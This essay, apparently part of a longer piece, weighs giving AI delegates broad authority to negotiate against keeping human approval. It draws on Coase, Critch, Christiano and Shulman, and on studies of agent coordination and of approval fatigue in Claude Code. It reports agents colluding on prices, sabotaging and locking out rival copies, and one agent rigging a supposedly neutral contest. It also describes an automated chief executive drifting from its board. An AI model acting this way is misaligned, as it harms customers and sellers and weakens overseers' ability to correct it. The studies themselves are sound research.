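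Under votes that can overrule uses, the towns hand the reservoir to a common manager, which may be an AI system, and the manager acts unless enough of them object. This could save a large group a lot of time. With 20 principals who each object to a given use with an independent probability of 0.05, a rule of unanimous approval blocks 64 percent of uses. If it takes four objections to stop a use, 98 percent go ahead. However, a principal can lose the vote and have its resources used for something it opposed. A council would be giving up its veto in advance, for decisions that nobody has yet described. Of the three remedies, this one requires the widest grant of authority and comes closest to matching the speed of systems that act without asking anyone.

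### A handful of governments

Carl Shulman, who has worked out detailed scenarios for superhuman AI, reaches the more optimistic conclusion by another route. In 2021 he replied to Andrew Critch's story of companies whose boards gradually stop checking on their AI managers. He argued that if each major government had AI advisers at least aligned enough not to lie blatantly about a coming catastrophe, they would tell leaders that an unregulated race was likely to kill everyone, the leaders included. The leaders would then have both a strong motive and the means to stop the race.

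Shulman's case depends heavily on how few governments would need to agree. He noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, and that AI and computing were even more concentrated. A handful of such powers could force a slowdown on everyone else. They are few enough to bargain with one another, and rich enough to sacrifice a lot for safety while staying ahead of smaller rivals. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than preventing human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman thinks the situation would resemble nuclear deterrence more than climate policy, because leaders would be saving their own lives.

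If each principal says yes with a probability of 0.95, three principals all agree 86 percent of the time, while 20 all agree only 36 percent of the time. The advisers also need no authority to commit anyone, because they only have to warn their principals and perhaps draft the terms, which an exploratory mandate allows. The principals already have the power to act on the warning. An AI delegate's inability to sign agreements therefore matters little if the ones that decide the future are a few bargains between heads of government.

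Shulman said the balance could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. He also granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he again discussed how trustworthy AI advisers could change government and the international treaties the world would need.

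The belief that such bargains are hopeless may be partly habit. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why it is difficult to agree not to build more dangerous AI. She notes that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the arms race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. This supports Shulman's view that few people need to agree. It also counts somewhat against him, because these four needed no AI adviser to warn them and were racing anyway. People in such positions can presumably commit their organisations to a lot. If they still have no agreement, the obstacle is more likely to be distrust or disagreement over terms than a lack of authority.

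### Whether AI systems have goals to merge

Dai's argument is strongest if AI systems can merge, and Christiano also supposes, in his ninth failure, that AI systems may find it easier to unite than people do. Current models may not have the kind of goals that a merger needs. Developers don't write a utility function into a language model, so the question is whether it chooses as if it had one.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that AI models' preferences became more coherent as the models grew. When asked to choose between pairs of outcomes, larger models were less often indifferent and less often had circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. A single utility function also predicted their choices more accurately.

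A stricter test gave less clear results. Someone who prefers outcome A to outcome B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same collection and had an AI model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checking the results, they kept 100 sets of seven versions, ordered from weakest to strongest. The models then chose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. Each pairing of a set with an alternative formed a sequence, giving 3,000 sequences per model. A sequence passed if the model never became less likely to choose the outcome as it improved.

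Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41 percent of the sequences, and with reasoning it passed 59 percent. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54 and 74 percent, so coherence didn't always increase with size. Many of the failures may be minor, because a single small dip is enough to fail a sequence. But to average their utility functions, two systems would first have to know them, and these results suggest that a function fitted to one set of choices may not apply to slightly different ones.

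Dai has said that merging doesn't depend on explicit utility functions. Two AI systems could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs, somewhat as two parents raise a child, but faster and with more control over the result. That seems possible in principle, but each system would need to check that the successor had the agreed values before handing over its resources. Nobody can yet reliably read a neural network's goals from its internals, and AI systems would have to solve that problem before relying on such a check.

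Even systems with perfectly clear goals would need more than a fixed average of those goals. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two players with different beliefs who build one machine to act for both. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would serve one player better without serving the other worse. Critch proved that under such a policy, the weight on each player has to shift over time in proportion to how well that player's beliefs predict what the machine observes.

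Suppose that two parties start with equal weight, and one puts the probability of a wet year at 0.8 while the other puts it at 0.4. After one wet year the weights are 2 to 1 in favor of the first party, and after three in a row they are 8 to 1. Both parties accept these terms because each expects its own forecasts to come true. A merger between parties with different beliefs is therefore also a bet, and the worse forecaster may end up with almost no say. An AI system might accept that risk, but a town council seems very unlikely to vote for it.

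### How well AI agents coordinate today

Agents built on current models coordinate easily in some situations and very badly in others. They can coordinate quickly when they all have the same simple goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same good and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still colluded by matching one another's public prices to the penny. Customers had no say in this, and it is the kind of fast agreement at other people's expense that Dai's argument predicts.

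Anthropic tested agents with conflicting instructions by giving three copies of a model the same software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Copies of every model tested soon began to sabotage each other, for instance by disabling accounts or writing scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked out the others.

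In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by holding a contest to see which version of the software performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers then conceded. The agents reached this collective agreement faster than a human committee probably could have, but the losers had no evident authority to abandon the tasks they had been instructed to do.

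Copies of one model have an advantage in coordinating because each can guess what the others will do from what it would do itself. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They told models only that the other players were running the same model, and had them play single rounds without communicating. A score of 0 meant matching the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, a standard benchmark for uncoordinated play, and 1 meant the best joint result. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four.

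Thinking alike helps players when they should make the same move but hurts them when they should make different ones. In games that reward different moves, several smaller open models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. The open models also did poorly in teams of two or three once each agent had three options. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the two leading models in teams because it would have cost too much, so it's unclear whether their success in pairs extends to larger groups. Anthropic saw the same tendency on a larger scale. In one experiment, agents sharing a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

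Agents from different developers lack even the advantage of thinking alike. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, has to name it. The pair gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, but the players have not agreed on what it signals. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5. If Bob has to guess what the light means, the pair averages 0.

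Removing the wall is therefore the sensible choice, but leading models often used the light. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro treated "cat" as the natural meaning of "on", while GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning. More capable models weren't reliably better, and some small models played correctly. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy reduced how often it removed the wall from about 75 percent to about 5 percent.

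When Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same written principles for coordination, the agents consistently took the safe 5 points. Principals, such as several towns, could similarly approve common rules for their delegates once, before talks began. That could prevent some of the misunderstandings that a human would otherwise have to sort out.

Agents also struggle with longer tasks. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) put teams of agents into a survival game where they had to mine, build and fight together. At the hardest setting, 13 models averaged about 6 percent of the maximum reward. GPT-5.4 was second best at the tasks one agent could manage alone, but it earned only 4.2 percent of the reward for coordination, compared with 17.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Teams of different models made more progress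 on the solo tasks than teams of copies of one model, but coordinated less well. Communication between agents helped coordination more than any other factor the researchers varied.

Stronger models have since replaced many of those in these tests, and the change from sabotage to truces between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 shows how quickly results can change. Relying on AI systems to stay bad at coordinating would be rash. But Anthropic also concluded that coordination doesn't arise by itself from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individual agents. Poor coordination would help people only up to a point, since their own delegates run on the same kinds of models. If AI systems that serve nobody can't agree on what a light means, the towns' delegates may have trouble agreeing too.

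### What divides the two views

Neither side denies that people lose time and some deals by keeping the power to approve agreements. They differ over which agreements decide who ends up with influence. In Dai's view, influence comes from continual cooperation among AI systems, in many deals too small or too fast for a council to consider individually. People then lose something with every approval, and the losses compound. Shulman expects a few large agreements to matter most, made early by governments that already hold most of the power. Delaying each of these by days or weeks would do little harm unless the danger arrived sooner.

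They also disagree about how much better a merger is than a contract. Parties that merge have no agreement left to enforce, whereas the towns need meters, courts and some trust. If AI delegates can make ordinary agreements easy to monitor and hard to break, people could get most of the benefits of a merger and keep an AI they can switch off. If delegates can't do this, corrigibility puts people at a competitive disadvantage, and wider mandates would remove only part of it.

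How much influence people keep also depends on their starting share of the world's resources. With 99 percent, they could be slow and somewhat disunited and still keep most of their influence. If they started with only half, they would have much less room for delay, and some of the AI systems they needed to bargain with might already be acting together by then.

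## The case for giving AI delegates broad authority

An AI company might be willing to pay a photographer a few cents to train a model on one picture. Neither side would spend an hour negotiating over that amount, so the company either takes the picture without paying or leaves it out. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) proposes that AI delegates negotiate such licences for individual artists. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that delegates could collect small payments for their users in return for visiting websites.

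Approving each of these payments individually would cost more than the payment is worth. People who favour broad mandates think the largest gains from AI delegates come from deals like these, and that a principal who keeps the final say over each deal gives up nearly all of those gains.

### Transaction costs and Coase's argument

Economists call the effort of making a deal its transaction costs. These include learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, *The Coasean Singularity*). Obadia (2026) argues in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, that AI is making these costs collapse.

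*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes the classic argument about bargaining costs. If bargaining costs nothing and the law makes clear who holds a right, the parties will trade until the right is used in the most valuable way, whoever held it first. Suppose a music venue earns an extra $2,000 by staying open until 2 a.m., and the noise costs its only neighbour $1,300 in lost sleep. Under these conditions, the venue will stay open late whoever holds the right. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the venue can buy permission for, say, $1,600, and both are better off. If the venue has a right to play, it will refuse to close early, because the neighbour would pay at most $1,300.

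On a slow night, when late opening would earn only $800, the venue closes early whether or not it has the right to play. Without that right, it can't afford to buy the neighbour's permission. If it has the right, the neighbour can pay it $1,000 to close. The law still determines who pays whom, which matters a great deal to both.

Coase used costless bargaining as a benchmark, but real bargaining is often too expensive. When it is, governments tend to impose a general rule, such as a midnight curfew, which suits slow nights but not busy ones.

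### How much the delegate may decide

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes very wide authority for personal AI delegates. Its author, Seb Krier, leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a delegate sets a high price for diesel trucks to use the street because its owner's child has asthma. An approaching truck's delegate either pays the residents or picks another route. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, the residents' delegates drop their price to zero.

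The delegate can therefore spend its owner's money and sell exemptions from the owner's rights. Krier imagines it doing so in a million background transactions that the owner never sees. Most deals would be enforced by reputation systems and automated escrow, in which software holds the money until both sides have done their part, with the courts as a fallback. People would choose a delegate, tune it to their values and vote on the default rights, such as whether residents are entitled to quiet. For some community decisions, Krier would replace payments with equal votes, though delegates could take part in those too.

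Shahidi and colleagues, who are economists, are more cautious. Their delegates can also search, bargain and pay without help, but each must learn when to act alone and when to defer to its principal, a boundary they leave to future research. They expect people to adopt delegates first where they already hire human agents, as in property and job search. Anthropic's Project Deal has already tried out a marketplace run by Claude. Better identity checks and reputation records would make contracts cheaper to enforce, but Shahidi and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the person who relied on a delegate or the firm that built or deployed it should pay for harm it causes. They expect people to spend more of their effort on judgement and oversight.

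Supporters of broad authority point out that people often settle because they have little time to negotiate. A delegate limited only by computing power can run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. A principal who had to approve every offer would lose much of that advantage.

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives delegates less power. Delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator, which hears each side's private information without passing it on. They ask their principals about important points they are unsure of, and come back with a proposal. This is an exploratory mandate, or at most a mandate with ratification. The paper gives AI more authority over disputes than over deals. Parties could agree in advance to use an AI adjudicator that automatically releases money from escrow or imposes penalties, though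 either side could pay for a human review or eventually go to court.

Forethought's version suits deals that are worth someone's attention. Deals worth a few cents need at least a bounded mandate.

### A thousand households and a music venue

Now suppose the venue has 1,000 neighbouring households with a right to quiet after midnight. The figures are illustrative. Late opening costs 900 of them 50 cents a night each and another 90 of them $5 each. The last ten have newborns or early shifts, and it costs them $40 each. The total is $1,300, as before, so a busy night still creates $700 of value.

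If each household spent 20 minutes negotiating and valued its time at $15 an hour, the bargaining would cost $5,000 in total, so nobody would start. Delegates might do it for a cent each, or $10 in total. Each household would set its terms once, for example by allowing up to 20 late nights a year at no less than 60 cents a night. Suppose the delegates ask for 60 cents, $6 or $45 per household, depending on the household's loss. The venue pays $1,530 in total and keeps $470. It puts the money in escrow, a sound meter checks the volume and the closing time, and the households receive their payments in the morning. An arbitrator or a court handles disputed readings. Each household gets a monthly statement and can change its terms or withdraw the mandate.

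If every household must approve every late night, and each approval takes two minutes, the approvals cost $500 of the $700. For most households, reading the request is as much of a burden as the noise. All 1,000 must also say yes by the deadline. If each does so with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, they all approve about once in 23,000 nights. The delegates can still find a price and the escrow can still pay it out, but the deal nearly always fails because every household has to consent.

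Bounded mandates solve the problem of inattention, because delegates always reply, but not the problem of holdouts. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what the decision is worth to them. Mailath and Postlewaite prove that, under mild conditions, if these values are independent, the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes falls to zero as the group grows. In one example, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer.

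The venue can't tell which ten households lose $40. If it offers everyone the same amount, it must offer $40 to get them all to agree, a total of $40,000 for a night worth $2,000. If it pays each household whatever loss that household reports, they all have a reason to report $40. A loyal delegate would exaggerate too, perhaps more skilfully than its principal. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that might bargain with one another to limit automation, and notes that Coase himself acknowledged that private bargaining breaks down in large groups.

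Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with holdouts. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same payment. Krier argues that exaggerating can't increase a member's payment and might make the deal fail. That is true for members whose entries don't affect the price. But if the price has to satisfy everyone, the household with the highest entry sets it, and the venue is back to paying $40,000.

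The club could decide by majority instead. If the venue offered $1.50 per household, 900 households would each gain $1 and vote yes, while the ten worst affected would each lose $38.50. Krier also suggests charging people a percentage of the price they claim. At 5 percent, a false claim of $400 would cost $20 a night, which should discourage most bluffing. However, the parents of a newborn would have to pay $2 a night for truthfully claiming $40.

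The deal therefore requires households to give up their individual vetoes as well as grant their delegates broad authority. The households that suffer most from the noise have the most to lose by giving up their vetoes. Verified credentials, which Shahidi and colleagues expect delegates to use, might help them. A household that could prove it had a newborn could be paid more without encouraging others to exaggerate. The venue would need identity checks in any case, because a payment per household rewards anyone who can pose as several households.

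### Whether the delegate knows what its principal wants

Krier expects delegates to learn their owners' preferences from many conversations and from experience, though never perfectly. Shahidi and colleagues expect mistakes to remain because people can't fully describe what they want, and a delegate may misread what they do describe. They expect the problem to be worse when a decision involves many preferences. A person selling a house cares mostly about price and speed, but a buyer may care about the commute, the schools and dozens of other things. Selling quiet by the night is more like selling a house. A wrong guess costs a few dollars, and the household can correct it the following month.

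Mistakes can be hard to tell from preferences. In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, players who watered down the AI model's proposals often chose cautious, even-looking swaps instead. This counted as a loss only because every chip had a set value. In ordinary life, someone may prefer an even trade, and the delegate might learn this only because they rejected its proposal.

People may also dislike having a price on everything. One reader of Krier's essay, which the Cosmos Institute published, objected in a comment that much of the world it describes is already possible and that people hate it. Making delegates more accurate wouldn't remove that dislike.

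Another reader pointed out that some transaction costs are useful because people's willingness to bear them shows how much they care. A resident who spends an evening complaining about noise at a council meeting probably minds it a lot. If delegates can complain with no effort from residents, the council may get 1,000 complaints every night and learn little from them. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where AI makes it so easy to tailor applications that employers struggle to pick out the right candidates. They expect platforms to respond with small fees and other limits, which would bring back some of the transaction costs that delegates were supposed to remove.

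### Richer principals and better delegates

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three advantages a principal can have: access to a delegate at all, a better delegate, or more delegates. The venue could have all three. It might buy a stronger model than its neighbours can afford and run hundreds of copies to test which offers the neighbours are likely to accept.

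Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and proposes public vouchers so that everyone can afford a basic delegate. But Shahidi and colleagues note that if a delegate's performance depends on how much computing it uses, its price could rise with the stakes, so the comparison with phones may not hold. They also expect the benefit of extra computing to level off eventually. The gap between delegates may not matter much in a deal over 60 cents, where even a brilliant negotiator has little to win, but it could matter far more in a merger or a treaty.

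Delegates can also benefit people who don't use them. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, players trading without assistance gained 21.6 percent more surplus when others used the Delegate, because it made better offers. But everyone in those games had access to the same model, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a strong delegate faced a weak one. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a test of bargaining between AI agents, models of various sizes performed poorly in asymmetric settings.

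Delegates with broad authority could get poorer households a better price by bargaining together. Krier imagines the delegates of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming one price for a factory's extra pollution. But a household that badly needs cash may still accept a low price for lost sleep. Krier concedes this and treats the starting distribution of rights as a political choice.

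### Collusion

AI delegates that make it easy for 1,000 households to agree on what to charge a venue also make it easy for five venues to agree on what to pay the households. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), researchers told AI bidders to signal cooperation with low bids, match a rival's low bids and punish high ones. In ten-round runs, the agents lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result for the bidders. In a real auction, this would leave the seller with less. These agents were following instructions, but the agents in Anthropic's pricing game colluded when their only goal was profit.

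Human approval is a weak safeguard against cartels, because the people approving the deal are the ones who profit from it. A venue owner might happily sign a proposed price cap. The difficulty of running a cartel has given outsiders some protection, since its members need to meet, agree on terms and catch cheats. Delegates could make all of this easier.

Forethought also worries about larger conspiracies, including AI companies colluding against the rest of society and small groups plotting a coup. It still thinks developing some coordination tools would do more good than harm. The tools could help everyone else organise against such plots, and someone will probably build them anyway, with less care. Forethought therefore wants developers to choose carefully which tools to build, and sees less potential for misuse in transparent ones.

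But privacy makes this choice difficult. The venue's neighbours need to keep their minimum prices secret from the venue, and the same secrecy could hide a cartel from regulators. Forethought admits that it doesn't know how best to resolve a similar conflict in its proposal for AI matchmaking, where keeping data private would limit surveillance but allow collusion. Bryan (2025) says in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* that legislators still need to create rules on implicit collusion by algorithms.

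### From late-night noise to dangerous technology

Krier does not apply the argument to catastrophic risks. Someone who wants to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal, and no payment could make up for the result. Krier would have the state prohibit such acts outright. Krier hopes delegates could start with other disputes, such as those over office thermostats and parking, and perhaps one day help with conflicts between states.

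The case for broad authority is weaker for agreements between states to limit a dangerous technology than for the venue's deals, because human attention costs so little compared with the stakes. The households' approvals used up most of the gain from a late night. But if 100 officials, each costing $200,000 a year, spent six months reviewing a pact worth $100 billion, their time would cost 0.01 percent of its value. The delay could still do harm, but the cost of the officials' attention would not be a reason to give delegates broad authority.

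Mistakes are also harder for governments to correct. A household that loses a few dollars on a bad night can change its terms, but a government that gives up a military technology while its rival secretly keeps it may not get a second chance. The venue's neighbours can rely on escrow and the courts, while no court above governments can reliably force them to comply. Krier discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's related point that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later. Forethought hopes AI auditors could check compliance without revealing a country's secrets. But it says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist yet, and it expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses.

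Small deals can add up to lasting effects. If several venues buy late nights for years, families with young children may move away, and withdrawing the mandates won't bring them back. One household's limit of 20 nights a year wouldn't prevent this, because the change depends on how many nights the whole neighbourhood sells.

The argument for broad authority is strongest for the small decisions within a large agreement. Delegates could adjust a fishing quota under a signed treaty, and they could schedule inspections, trade unused allowances and settle minor discrepancies under one that limits the training of powerful AI models. Bryan asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than any human could understand. Ministers could instead sign a short treaty that fixed the main limits and specified which details the delegates may settle.

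## The case for people keeping the final decision

People who want humans to keep the final decision doubt that many councils would vote to narrow an AI delegate's mandate once they had widened it. They argue that by the time a council regretted the change, its neighbours would be making deals just as fast, and a town that went back to monthly meetings would lose out to them. This would make authority granted for speed hard to take back, even from a loyal delegate.

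### The board that stopped checking

Critch, an AI researcher, made this argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the post that Shulman was answering. Critch imagines software that can manage a company's staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Companies that use it work faster and handle more deals at once, so the others fall behind and automation spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes up to the chief executive. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another and form what Critch calls a "production web".

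These companies sell so many cheap goods that it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. Their board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water.

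Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers automate their work before managers do. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, and Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off soon rejoins, but the group still gets there. Fixing or closing one company would therefore change little.

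In the comments under the post, Critch described what happens inside a single company. At first the board holds regular check-ins with its automated chief executive and corrects it when its decisions stray from the board's wishes. But rivals are moving faster, so the board comes to see the check-ins as slow and bureaucratic, and increasingly tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to carry on anyway. It then makes many trade-offs that the board wishes it didn't have to make. Other boards are doing the same, and all of them wish the others would stop.

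The chief executive in this story follows its instructions, and its mandate widens because the boards never agreed to keep such mandates narrow. Suppose two rival companies each value their check-ins at 3, and a company that drops them alone takes business worth 5 from the other. If both keep the check-ins, each has 3, but if only one drops them, it has 5 and its rival has −2. Each company does better by dropping them whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up with 0 each instead of 3.

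The river pact was easier than a pact to keep check-ins would be, because no town could gain by leaving it. A check-in pact would need enforcement, and outsiders can't easily tell a real meeting from one where directors approve everything without scrutiny. Critch also points to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. But the boards could get such a pact without widening anyone's authority, since AI delegates could draft it under an exploratory mandate and the directors could sign it themselves.

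### Whether the chief executive is loyal

Christiano replied that the story assumes its conclusion. He argued that a chief executive aligned with the board would explain to the directors where the company was heading. The systems in the story know they could do much better for their principals, but they don't care. A system that keeps its principal content with each decision while drifting from what the principal really wants is, in Christiano's words, "a paradigm example of being misaligned". If he is right, the danger comes from misaligned AI, and the remedy is to align each system better.

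Christiano also thought that groups acting on human values would lose ground to competitors very slowly. In Christiano's estimate, a group that reinvests 95 percent of its income while everyone else reinvests 99 percent would lose about half its share of the world by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is simply proportional to reinvestment, the loss is nearer a third.) That is a small loss in return for spending 5 percent of income on living well, but the estimate covers only the effect of consumption. A board that takes two weeks over decisions its rivals make in seconds might lose far more than a few percent of its growth.

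Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that check-ins help maintain it. Treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect is unsafe when a system makes a great many decisions. If each decision preserves 99.99 percent of what the board cares about and the losses compound, 99 percent is left after 100 decisions, and a check-in then could correct the loss. After 10,000 decisions without a check-in, only 37 percent is left. The losses might not compound, since some errors cancel out and a good system corrects its own, but the example shows how a nearly aligned system could depend on regular correction.

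Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree but thought the systems in the story were very badly misaligned. Both agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

Another participant suggested that the dispute depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can correct the chief executive in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned. If the correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better. To help settle this, principals could leave delegates unchecked for a day, a week or a month, then review a sample of their decisions and measure what share they would have rejected. A share that rose steadily with time would support Critch's view, while Christiano's would gain support if the share stayed flat or the delegates had already flagged the doubtful decisions themselves.

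Each seems right about a different part of the story. A chief executive that warns its board honestly and then follows the board's instructions is trying to do what the board wants, so intent alignment doesn't stop boards from giving up their check-ins. But a loyal chief executive would be very unlikely to let its shareholders run out of water, and it would hand back control when they asked. A board with a loyal system could therefore always restore its check-ins, and the only obstacle would be losing business to rivals that didn't restore theirs.

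Shulman replied that loyal advisers would warn a few powerful governments in time, but this requires the danger to become plain at some point. Critch doubted that it would, because each step could be too small to bring leaders together. In 2021 Critch estimated a 10 percent or greater chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this way during this century, compared with about 3 percent for a takeover by a single power.

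### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader reason to worry about decisions made without people. It argues that institutions serve people in part because they can't function without them. Citizens influence a government by voting, but also because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Soldiers can refuse an order, and officials can apply a harsh rule gently. Companies also depend on people, as workers and customers. Wages make up about 60 percent of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent.

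If AI systems do the work that institutions now need people for, the institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if elections still take place on schedule. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Because these governments need their taxpayers less, they tend to answer to them less. Competition pushes institutions in the same direction, because companies that insist on strict human oversight are likely to lose ground to those that don't.

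The river towns currently need one another's councils to ratify a pact, but only because the law requires their votes for it to be binding. A legislature could quickly remove that requirement by passing a statute, whereas a government can't legislate away its need for soldiers unless machines can do the fighting. The legislature might well drop the council vote if neighbouring regions were signing pacts faster.

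Ratification can also remain a legal requirement but stop being a real check. Every act of the British Parliament still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Most people are glad of that change, because the power the monarch lost went to an elected body. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians may come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. If one system forecasts the river's flow, drafts the pact, briefs the councillors and runs the pumps, the councillors can still vote no, but they would have little to base a refusal on. Their vote remains a real check only while they have another source of information and the town could cope without the pact.

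*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In them, feedback always makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door, with people deciding whether to walk through it. A town that watched its neighbour lose control of its water might revoke its own delegate's mandate the same week.

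This is a fair criticism of any claim that the slide is inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and give reasons why it might fail. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which puts pressure on the institutions people would use to resist. People also tend to resist only when they can see harm, and the production web's customers enjoy cheap goods until late in the process.

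AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection in an online discussion of the paper, arguing that people who hold power want to keep it, so they would ask their AI systems whether a proposed change would cost them control. Loyal systems would tell them. One of the paper's co-authors replied that even perfectly loyal representatives might not solve collective problems. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might stop the race, or they might compete to make the first irrevocable threat. The co-author was unsure which, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

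### What people do when asked to approve

The best data on how approval works in practice come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, and it originally asked for permission before most actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used it from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

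Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, with highly experienced users stopping it in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This is some evidence that people who stop approving each step still pay attention. However, experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Software is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it.

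People were less involved in harder tasks. Across Anthropic's wider business, a human had some part in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Claude Code partly compensated for people's lower involvement by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

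Later figures give less support for relying on human approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. To find out how closely people were reading, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it would measure. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

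An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so putting a person behind the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user would. But Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check.

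In August Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Among business customers who had adopted it, users submitted about 25 percent more proposed code changes. Anthropic benefits commercially when people use the product more, and keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. Even so, the change shows how a mandate can widen in practice. Users can return to manual approval with a couple of keystrokes, but they give up some speed. The data don't show that they fear falling behind rivals, as Critch's boards do, and many may just dislike the interruptions.

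A council voting on a water pact is in a different position from a programmer facing the fiftieth prompt of the day. Even programmers look harder at larger questions, since they rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. The figures are therefore strong evidence against asking people to approve every small step, but much weaker evidence against asking them to approve a few important agreements.

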